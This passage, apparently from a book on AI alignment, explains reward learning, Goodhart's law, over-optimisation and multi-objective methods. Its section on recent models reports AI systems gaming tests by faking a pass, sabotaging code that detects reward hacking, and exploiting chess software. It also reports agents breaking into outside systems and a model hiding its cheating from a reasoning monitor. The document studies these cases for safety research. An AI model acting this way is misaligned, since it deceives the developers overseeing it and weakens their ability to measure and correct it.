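When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulation, they can compare a learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because two rewards can make the same behaviour optimal even if they differ by a scale factor or by the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), described earlier.

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores these differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form, in which any such added term cancels out, and then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Researchers can calculate it without training a policy.

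The EPIC distance between two reward functions can be misleading when rewards depend on chance. Suppose a light turns green or red at random after each of a robot's moves, and two reward functions both give 1,000 for green and −1,000 for red. One also gives 1 for each delivery, while the other subtracts 1. The rewards for the light make the two functions almost perfectly correlated, so the distance between them is close to 0. But the robot cannot affect the light, so its best behaviour is to make deliveries under the first function and avoid them under the second.

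Joar Skalse and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a family of distances called STARC. These use the environment's transition probabilities to average over the possible results of each action before comparing the rewards. The light then contributes nothing, and the two functions are far apart. Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance gives upper and lower limits on the most an agent could lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

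The calculation requires the true reward and the transition probabilities. Nobody has a true reward function for good conversation, so the distances are mainly useful for testing reward-learning methods in environments where the true reward is known. Chatbot developers have to rely on benchmarks and on expert checks of particular answers.

### Writing a critique or using a rubric first

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and immediately produces a score. Some newer ones write a critique of the answer first. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), Zachary Ankner and colleagues found that writing a critique raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.7 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.8 points for one with 70 billion. The critique gives the model more steps in which to check the answer before scoring it.

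In 2025, DeepSeek researchers built a reward model that writes its own principles for judging each question, applies them to the answers, and gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10. They ran the model many times on the same answers and added up the marks, which improved its accuracy. Adding the marks also makes the scale finer, so two answers that both get 7 in one run may get totals of 215 and 228 over 32 runs.

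A rubric is a list of criteria, each usually worth a number of points. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, uses more than 48,000 criteria written by doctors. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the software adds up the points and divides the total by the maximum. Points can be negative, for example for dangerous advice.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained language models using rubrics, scoring answers either by a fixed weighted sum of the criteria or by a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. The overall score worked better. In the paper's first version, the best method improved results on a set of HealthBench questions by up to 28%, relative to training with a judge that only rated each answer. The overall score can reflect that two criteria matter more together than apart, which fixed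 weights cannot do, but there is then no list of weights showing how much each criterion counts against the others.

These methods can retain more information than an ordinary reward model if developers save the result for each criterion, just as the hospital robot could store times and risks separately. If developers use only the total in training, the model cannot learn from the separate results, however thorough the critiques were.

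The judge may also be biased. Song's survey describes language-model judges that favour longer answers, answers from their own family of models, or the answer shown first. To counter these biases, developers can correct for length, use a judge from another family and reverse the order of the answers. A critique may not reveal such a bias. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always labelled (A). The models then chose (A) more often for new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

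Critiques and rubrics have a clearer advantage when checking an answer takes several steps, as with a proof or medical advice. They do less to settle disagreements about what people want. A rubric can include a criterion for the large loss that A causes the tenth person, which a vote between A and B cannot show. But whoever writes the rubric has to know about that loss and decide how many points it is worth.

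## Maximising an imperfect score

Handwritten rules, reward models and rubrics all score some options too high, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick one of these.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner scores a set of plans that are all truly worth 0. Each score includes a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so any one score is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of 10 such scores averages about 1.5, the highest of 100 about 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2, although the plan with the highest score is still worth 0. This overestimate keeps growing as the planner scores more plans, but more and more slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper limit of √(2 ln n) for the average highest of n scores.

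Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take such estimates at face value should expect the option they choose to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. The table gives figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, for three options with evenly spaced true values. A mistake in their original simulation had made the overestimates look much smaller, for example 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a spacing of 1.

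| Spacing between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse does not always lead to a worse choice. If all the errors have the same spread and the planner knows nothing else about the plans, the one with the highest score is still the best bet, and the planner merely expects too much from it. The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, an estimate of what such options are usually worth. If true values have a mean of m and a variance of τ², and a score has an error variance of σ², the adjusted score is

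m + (score − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose plans are worth about 45 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A careful study gives one plan a score of 50, with an error of about 1, and a rough guess gives a second plan a score of 60, with an error of about 10. Moving each score towards the average, and further when its error is larger, gives adjusted scores of 49.8 and 48, so the planner should take the first plan.

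Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on this remedy, objected that the right prior is often unclear and that a bad one could hide old mistakes. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. Someone who wants an accurate estimate for the chosen option may need a different method from someone who wants to minimise regret.

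### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. A basketball coach who picks players by height can encounter most of them.

In regressional Goodhart, the score is an imperfect guide to the goal. Height helps in basketball, but so do speed and skill, so the tallest applicants will usually be worse than their height suggests. The optimiser's curse is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayesian adjustments like the one above can correct for it.

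In extremal Goodhart, selection goes beyond the range in which the score tracked the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A coach who had only seen players between 1.7 and 2.1 metres tall could not have learned from them that extra height would eventually make players worse. *Embedded Agency* points out that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

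In causal Goodhart, the score is correlated with the goal, but raising the score does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and a language model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

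Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone manipulates the score. A player who knows that the coach chooses by height can wear thicker soles. An AI system capable enough to work out how its evaluator assigns scores can do something similar.

### Which proxies are safe to maximise

It would help to know in advance which proxies can lead an agent astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward. In symbols, with J₁ for the expected true return and J₂ for the expected proxy return, there are policies π and π′ such that

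J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. A proxy can also ignore differences in the rooms' importance. Giving 1 for every room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

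These results hold when the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also act at random, even the first proxy becomes hackable. Suppose the robot cleans the attic half the time and no other room. It averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it gets 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

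Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. They assumed an environment with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable, and considered all policies, including random ones. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so each reward has a single direction in which a policy improves fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other.

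Considering only a finite set of policies can avoid the problem, but considering only policies that do well on the proxy does not. For every finite set, there is at least one unhackable pair of non-constant rewards that rank the policies differently. Unlike the earlier result about omitted attributes, the theorem does not assume limited resources.

Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict definition because researchers cannot predict which policies training will pass through, but they acknowledge that a hackable proxy may be safe under limited optimisation.

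Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less demanding test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The test starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable, and fails the test, if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Maximising a proxy that passes may not produce the best policy, but the result will earn at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The 2025 paper proves that, under its assumptions, a reward corrected by its human-feedback method passes the test.

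### Why rare, enormous errors are worse

The harm from selecting high-scoring options depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose an option's true value is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its score is that value plus an independent error, and the agent finds an option that scores 10.

If the errors follow the same normal distribution as the true values, a score of 10 most likely combines a true value of about 5 with an error of about 5. A value of 10 in either one alone would be far rarer than two values of 5. The option is therefore very good, but its true value is only about half its score.

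Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so that very large ones are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the probability density of an error falls off as 1/x³, an error near 10 is much more likely than a true value near 5. The average true value of an option that scores 10 is then about 0.3, and for an option that scores 100 it is about 0.03. As the agent finds options with higher and higher scores, their expected true value falls back towards the average for all options.

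El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the score does nothing for the true value, and strong when it lowers the true value. They proved that which of these occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. Without that assumption, the tail alone does not decide the outcome. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is low, so maximising the score drives the true value to its minimum.

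Heavy-tailed errors in the score can also make the penalty for moving away from the starting model ineffective. Developers usually measure that distance by the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model writes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with such errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence while being no more useful than the starting model.

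For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x², so one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A model that writes such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the original model. Its average score rises by about 2,000. If scores instead followed a standard normal distribution, the top one in a trillion answers would score about 7, and the same change would raise the average by about 0.007.

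Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in open reward models and found that the score distributions appeared to have light tails. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reward hacking seen with these models, though other sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how a language model's true quality changes as it is trained to score higher. This required far more judgements than they could collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

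They used best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for n = 10 and 2.4 for n = 1,000.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then often fell. With the starting model's gold score set at 0, two simple formulas fitted the curves well:

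- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 4 the gold score has fallen to 0.8, the same as at d = 1.

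Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so researchers could roughly predict the curve for a proxy they had not yet trained. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but that score did not peak noticeably earlier. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score reached at a given distance, but not the gold score. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

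The gold standard was itself a reward model, so any errors in its scores counted as true quality. Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating the curves to more capable models. The models they tested were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and they thought the curves might not hold for models that could.

### A newer formula and the case for averaging

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the most that a language model can gain on the reward it is trained on. Earlier work had treated this gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence. The new formula is

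gain = λ × [KL(π₀‖π) + KL(π‖π₀)],

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The sum in brackets, called the Jeffreys divergence, measures the distance between the two models in both directions.

The proof uses the earlier formula for the best policy, with λ in place of β. By that formula, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/λ minus a constant. Averaging both sides over the new model's answers and subtracting their averages over the old model's answers gives the Jeffreys divergence on the left and the gain divided by λ on the right.

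Suppose the starting model writes A or B with equal probability, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and λ = 1. The best policy writes A with probability 0.73, so the gain in expected reward is 0.23, the same as the Jeffreys divergence. If rewards are normally distributed under the starting model, the new formula gives the old square-root rule.

The formula uses the reward that developers optimise, which is a proxy for the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that an error in this proxy changes an answer's weight exponentially. If the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point, the best policy under the proxy multiplies that answer's weight by e^(1/λ), before rescaling. This factor is 2.7 when λ = 1 and about 22,000 when λ = 0.1, so a small error in the reward can have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

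They also proved that averaging reward models helps if the models are independent and their errors cancel out on average. With n such models, the true reward after training approaches the ideal one at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many models. As with KataGo's value network, however, averaging does not remove an error that all the estimates share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left such systematic errors for future work, and their experiments did not test the averaging theorem.

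In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in a setup similar to that of Gao and colleagues. Scoring each answer by the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, greatly reduced over-optimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in their later training, but pretraining several models is much more expensive.

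Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods for summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-n selection came close to the theoretical limit with up to 10,000 answers, while two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. This doesn't make best-of-n selection safer at a given distance, because a method that raises the proxy efficiently also exploits its errors efficiently. Best-of-n selection also requires the model to write n answers to every question.

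### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues offer a broader explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to three forces. Compression turns a rich set of aims into a simple score, so very different behaviours can get the same score. Amplification is the pressure that training creates to raise the score. Co-adaptation happens when developers repeatedly update the evaluator and the language model together, and the two come to share blind spots.

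The hypothesis predicts that, among behaviours with the same score, training will favour the easiest. Suppose a checker gives 1 point for a correct final answer and ignores the reasoning. A model succeeds 20% of the time when it tries to solve the problem properly, and 40% of the time when it guesses from familiar patterns and then writes plausible reasoning. Both methods earn the same score when they succeed, but guessing earns twice as much on average, so training makes it more common.

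Wang and colleagues divide reward hacking into four levels. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. It may replace the required reasoning with a shortcut and fabricate an explanation. It may exploit the judge's biases. It may also change the environment in which the score is computed, for example by rewriting a program's tests. In an older example of the last level, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

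Some parts of the hypothesis have better support than others. Different behaviours can share a score as a matter of arithmetic. Over-optimisation experiments like those of Gao and colleagues provide evidence for the second force, and the experiments on multi-reward hacking described earlier show models settling on an easy reward. But the hypothesis comes from a survey, which uses it to organise other people's results. The claims that the three forces interact and that models advance through the four levels as they become more capable need their own tests. Researchers could, for instance, give two behaviours identical rewards, vary how hard each is to learn, and check whether training always favours the easier one.

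### Reward hacking in recent models

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents that described possible cheats, then trained it on programming tasks that came from Anthropic's real training process and that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat ended the test program early with an exit code that signals success, so the software recorded a pass although no test had run.

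Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other situations. It cooperated with malicious users more often and sometimes reasoned about hiding its aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat questions made its behaviour look good in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

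When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer learning to connect cheating with being untrustworthy. They chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model about cheats, so the study shows what can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does.

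Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, rising with the credit it gave to attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

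*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win a game against a chess engine. Once the models had inferred that the engine was too strong to beat with legal moves, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test would score them.

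### Limiting how hard an agent maximises

Designers can reduce the harm from a flawed score by optimising for it less strongly. The most common method is the KL penalty described above. The penalty applies to every change from the starting model, good or bad, so it also discourages real improvements and tends to preserve the starting model's faults. It gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors in the score.

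Laidlaw and colleagues argued for a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy makes rare behaviour common. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. If designers measure both gains in standard deviations and write χ² for the divergence, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]/ρ.

With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee falls to about 0.07. The formula's subtracted term grows with distance, which is a reason for caution. To use the formula, a designer has to estimate the correlation, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

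The simplest limit is early stopping, where developers end training, or choose from fewer answers, before the true value starts to fall. They lose whatever improvement was still available, and they have to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold score. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate it beforehand for general-purpose AI, because the true goal can't be written down and the tail of the error can't be found. They therefore want a limit on optimisation with a safety margin.

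This argument supports caution more strongly than it supports any particular limit. The theorems behind it cover specific probability distributions, and the claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI is a judgement. If developers don't know the breaking point, they also don't know how large a margin they need. They can still check a model's real performance during training, which may catch a gradual decline in time but not a sudden one.

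In 2015 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an agent that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of options drawn from a trusted source, such as plans that people would actually make. With q = 1%, the agent might generate 1,000 such plans, rank them by score, and pick one of the top 10 at random. If one human plan in 100,000 would cause a disaster, the quantiliser's chance of choosing such a plan is at most 100 times that, or one in 1,000. The bound holds however inaccurate the score is for disastrous plans, because the agent makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source.

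Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. A dangerous answer can be selected only if it is among the n sampled answers, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance that any one answer is dangerous. Keeping n at 100 therefore limits the risk, and raising it to 10,000 makes that limit 100 times higher.

A quantiliser will often pass over the best plan, and it can't choose a plan that the trusted source would never produce. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of ten steps can make a dangerous sequence up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it would be under the trusted source. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to predict further ahead.

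Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough. The agent might take the first plan whose score passes a threshold. This saves computation and reduces the optimiser's curse, because the agent doesn't search for the most overrated plan. But dangerous options can also pass. If the hospital robot accepts any route with a score of at least −10, it may take route A, which is slow but safe, or route B, which has a collision on one trip in twenty. If the designer sets the threshold too high, only plans with badly inflated scores may pass.

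| Method | What it costs | When it protects poorly |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Some real improvement | Heavy-tailed errors |
| Early stopping | Later improvement | The true value falls suddenly or nobody measures it |
| Quantiliser | The best plans | The trusted source often produces dangerous plans |
| Satisficing | Value above the threshold | Dangerous options also pass |

### Signs that the score and the goal have parted

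The clearest sign that maximising a score has stopped improving a model is that the score keeps rising while an independent measure stalls or falls. Developers can get such a measure by asking experts to judge a sample of answers, or by running tests that were not used to train the model. Both take time and money, and the measure loses its independence if developers keep choosing whichever version does best on it.

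The true reward can rise with the proxy and then suddenly collapse. Skalse and colleagues cite examples from Borja Ibarz and colleagues and from Alexander Pan and colleagues. Pan and colleagues tested deliberately flawed rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Occasional checks may miss a sudden collapse, so developers need to check more often when the score jumps or the model's behaviour changes.

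Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a warning sign that is easier to obtain. If the reward models agreed about the starting model's answers but give very different scores to the new ones, the language model is probably producing answers unlike those in their training data. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because the reward models may share a mistake. Simple statistics can also help. If answers double in length but experts see no improvement, the score is probably rewarding length.

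Researchers can detect cheating in programming by setting tasks that nobody can complete honestly. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so a model that passes has written code to fit those particular tests, altered the tests or ignored the instructions. Such tasks detect only the kinds of cheating that their designers thought to make possible.

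Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a second language model, used as a monitor, could often detect cheating this way because the first model wrote that it planned to get round the tests. When they added the monitor's output to the reward and trained strongly enough, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The researchers recommended keeping the monitor out of the reward. Developers can then still use it to detect cheating, but not directly to train the cheating away.

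## Keeping several values until the decision

Developers who keep a monitor out of the reward have a second measurement to compare with the reward. They can go further and keep every measure separate until the agent has to act. The agent then needs a way to learn from several values and a rule for choosing between options that score differently on those values.

### Learning a set of policies

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector of rewards at each step. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, explain that the agent learns which vector of returns to expect from each action, then applies a utility function that the designer supplies. It can also learn from the same experience what would be best under other utility functions, because a trip that took 7 minutes without a collision gives the same information about time and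 safety whatever weights the hospital uses. In multi-policy learning, the agent uses this experience to learn a policy for each of many possible utility functions.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent learns these policies, someone selects one, the agent carries it out, and an overseer reviews the result. Suppose the hospital selects plan C and then receives complaints. If the managers decide they gave safety too little weight, they can switch to plan A without retraining the robot. If collisions are twice as common as predicted, the robot needs more training. If the complaints are about noise, which no entry in the vector measures, engineers have to change the system itself.

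Separate values also make choices easier to explain. The robot can report that plan C is 3 minutes faster than plan A but adds a 2% chance of a collision. A robot that learned only from a combined score could not give those figures.

The number of policies can become very large. Suppose a robot passes 20 forks, and at the nth fork it can save 2ⁿ seconds by accepting 2ⁿ units of risk. It has about a million possible policies, and none beats another on both time and risk. If the hospital only uses a weighted sum, it needs just two of these policies, the one that takes every shortcut and the one that takes none. Designers who expect more complicated preferences can train one network that takes the preferences as an input, instead of storing a separate policy for each.

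### Limits and strict priorities

A hospital that knows how much risk it will accept can set a limit and let the robot minimise time within it. In the earlier example, the fastest plan with an average collision chance of at most 3% was to take route C two-thirds of the time and route B one-third. A common algorithm for constrained decision processes finds such a plan by adjusting the collision penalty during training.

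Suppose the penalty rises by 5 for each percentage point above the limit and falls by 5 for each point below it. At a penalty of 65, B has a total cost of 8.25 and C has 8.3, so the robot takes B. B's collision chance is two points above the limit, so the penalty rises to 75. The robot then takes C, which is one point below the limit, and the penalty falls to 70. The robot takes C again, and the penalty returns to 65. Repeating this cycle gives exactly the right mixture, and the designer never had to decide how many minutes a collision is worth. But a developer who ends training at 65 and keeps only the latest policy gets a robot that always takes B and exceeds the limit.

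Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, applies this method to language models. People judged the helpfulness and harmfulness of answers separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements, then maximised the average reward while limiting the average cost. After three rounds of training, the proportion of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%.

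A limit on the average harm score can still allow serious harm. If 99 answers each score −1 and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. A developer who cares about the worst answers has to limit how often high scores occur.

Strict priorities suit a hospital that wants to consider speed only after safety. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues published algorithms for learning with such priorities. One type learns a separate value for each objective. It discards every action whose value on the first objective is too far below the best, then does the same for each remaining objective in order. Another type improves the policy on the second objective while keeping its performance on the first close to the best level it has reached.

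These algorithms need a tolerance because learned values almost never tie exactly, so without one, speed would hardly ever affect the choice. But a tolerance can make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the tolerance is two percentage points and the robot can take route C, with a 2% risk, or a faster route with a 4% risk. Both are within two points of the safest option, so it takes the faster one. If the hospital reopens route A, which has no risk, the 4% route is no longer within two points of the safest option, and the robot takes C.

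### Several readings of a goal

A designer may not know which objective is right. Suppose a manager asks a robot to clear out a storeroom. The manager probably wants everything removed, but may want only the empty boxes gone. The robot could follow a bold plan and throw everything away, or a cautious plan and remove only the boxes.

| Plan | Remove everything | Remove only boxes | Average with 90% on the first reading | Worst case |
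|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging picks the bold plan here, but only because the first reading has a probability above 80%. The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so it picks the cautious plan and would do so even if the second reading had a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

Both rules also depend on how the designer scales the two readings. Adding 30 to both scores in the second column doesn't change which plan is better under that reading, and the bold plan still leads by 3 on average. But the bold plan's worst case becomes 10 and the other plan's becomes 4, so the worst-case rule now picks the bold plan. Multiplying the original second column by 10 makes the average −11 for the bold plan and 7.6 for the other, so averaging now picks the other plan.

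A third rule compares regrets, meaning how much each plan loses by not being the best one. The bold plan could lose 24 and the cautious plan 6, so this rule picks the cautious plan. Adding 30 to the second column doesn't change the regrets.

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a way to find objectives that the designer could plausibly have meant. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and assumes that this reward leads to good behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given objective is the true one is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a designer with that objective would have written this reward.

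In one example, the designer rewards a robot for reaching a target across grass and dirt, but forgets that it might meet lava. Because no lava appeared in training, many different values for lava fit the designer's choice equally well. The robot keeps all these possibilities and plans cautiously, so it goes around the lava. This method is useful when an agent will face situations its designer did not consider, but the same caution can make a robot avoid a harmless new carpet.

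### Asking a person

The storeroom robot could also ask the manager. If the answer is reliable, the robot scores 10 with 90% probability and 4 otherwise, an average of 9.4. This is 2.4 more than it expects from the bold plan, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 2.4. If the manager gives the wrong answer with probability e and the robot follows it, the average is 9.4 − 7.8e. Asking is then worthwhile only if e is below about 31%, even if the question itself takes nothing off the score.

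In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to learn from what the person says and does. In later work on an off switch, they showed that a robot that is uncertain about its goal can expect to do at least as well by letting a person stop it, if the person makes good decisions.

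The storeroom robot's incentive to ask depends on its uncertainty. If it gives the second reading zero probability, it expects to gain nothing by asking. Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that a robot in an assistance game may also stop accepting correction if its designer left the true objective out of the possibilities it considers.

Sometimes an AI system has to decide before a person can answer. Vamplew and colleagues describe an automated factory in which a parrot gets loose. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. It could ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if it can't reach anyone. But if the parrot flies into the production line, the system has to act immediately and report its decision for later review.

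### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the best-known defence of a single reward, is about how intelligence arises. It argues that in a complex world, maximising any one of many different rewards would require perception, memory, planning and social skills. A squirrel that tries only to minimise hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead squirrels that might steal them. The main practical example is AlphaZero, which learned many aspects of Go from wins and losses alone. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

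Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward could account for knowledge, learning and imitation, but they disagree that it could account for social intelligence or the full use of language, which involve conflicting aims. For example, someone may want to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust.

The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case that a general method for maximising reward would also solve. Vamplew's group replies that a single reward is just a vector with one entry. In their essay, they recall Richard Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

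A vector can carry more information than one number. But Silver and colleagues define an agent as something that acts on its full history, so many of the earlier results about Markov rewards don't apply to their proposal. A designer could wait until the end of a task, apply almost any rule to everything that happened, and give the agent the result as a single reward. Such a reward still couldn't express strict priorities in general.

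The essay's stronger objection is that such an agent would learn slowly. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to maximise deliveries in a shift as long as its battery charge ends above a threshold. The charge can rise above the threshold and fall below it again, so nobody knows the score until the shift ends. A robot with a single reward gets zero for hundreds of steps and then one number, while a robot with a vector of rewards learns about deliveries and battery use at every step.

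Changing goals are a better argument for vectors, because an agent that has seen only a combined reward cannot separate that reward into its parts. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a model-based agent could keep its predictions about the world, but say it would need many examples of the new reward. It would need them only if it had to learn the reward from experience, and not if a designer gave it a new formula to apply to its model's predictions. Vectors therefore help most when an agent has no such model or would take too long to plan again.

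The disagreement about safety centres on another example from Silver and colleagues, an agent that receives 1 point for each round pebble it collects. They suggest that the agent might learn to use vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this example to the paperclip thought experiment and argue that agents need separate objectives for safety and ethics.

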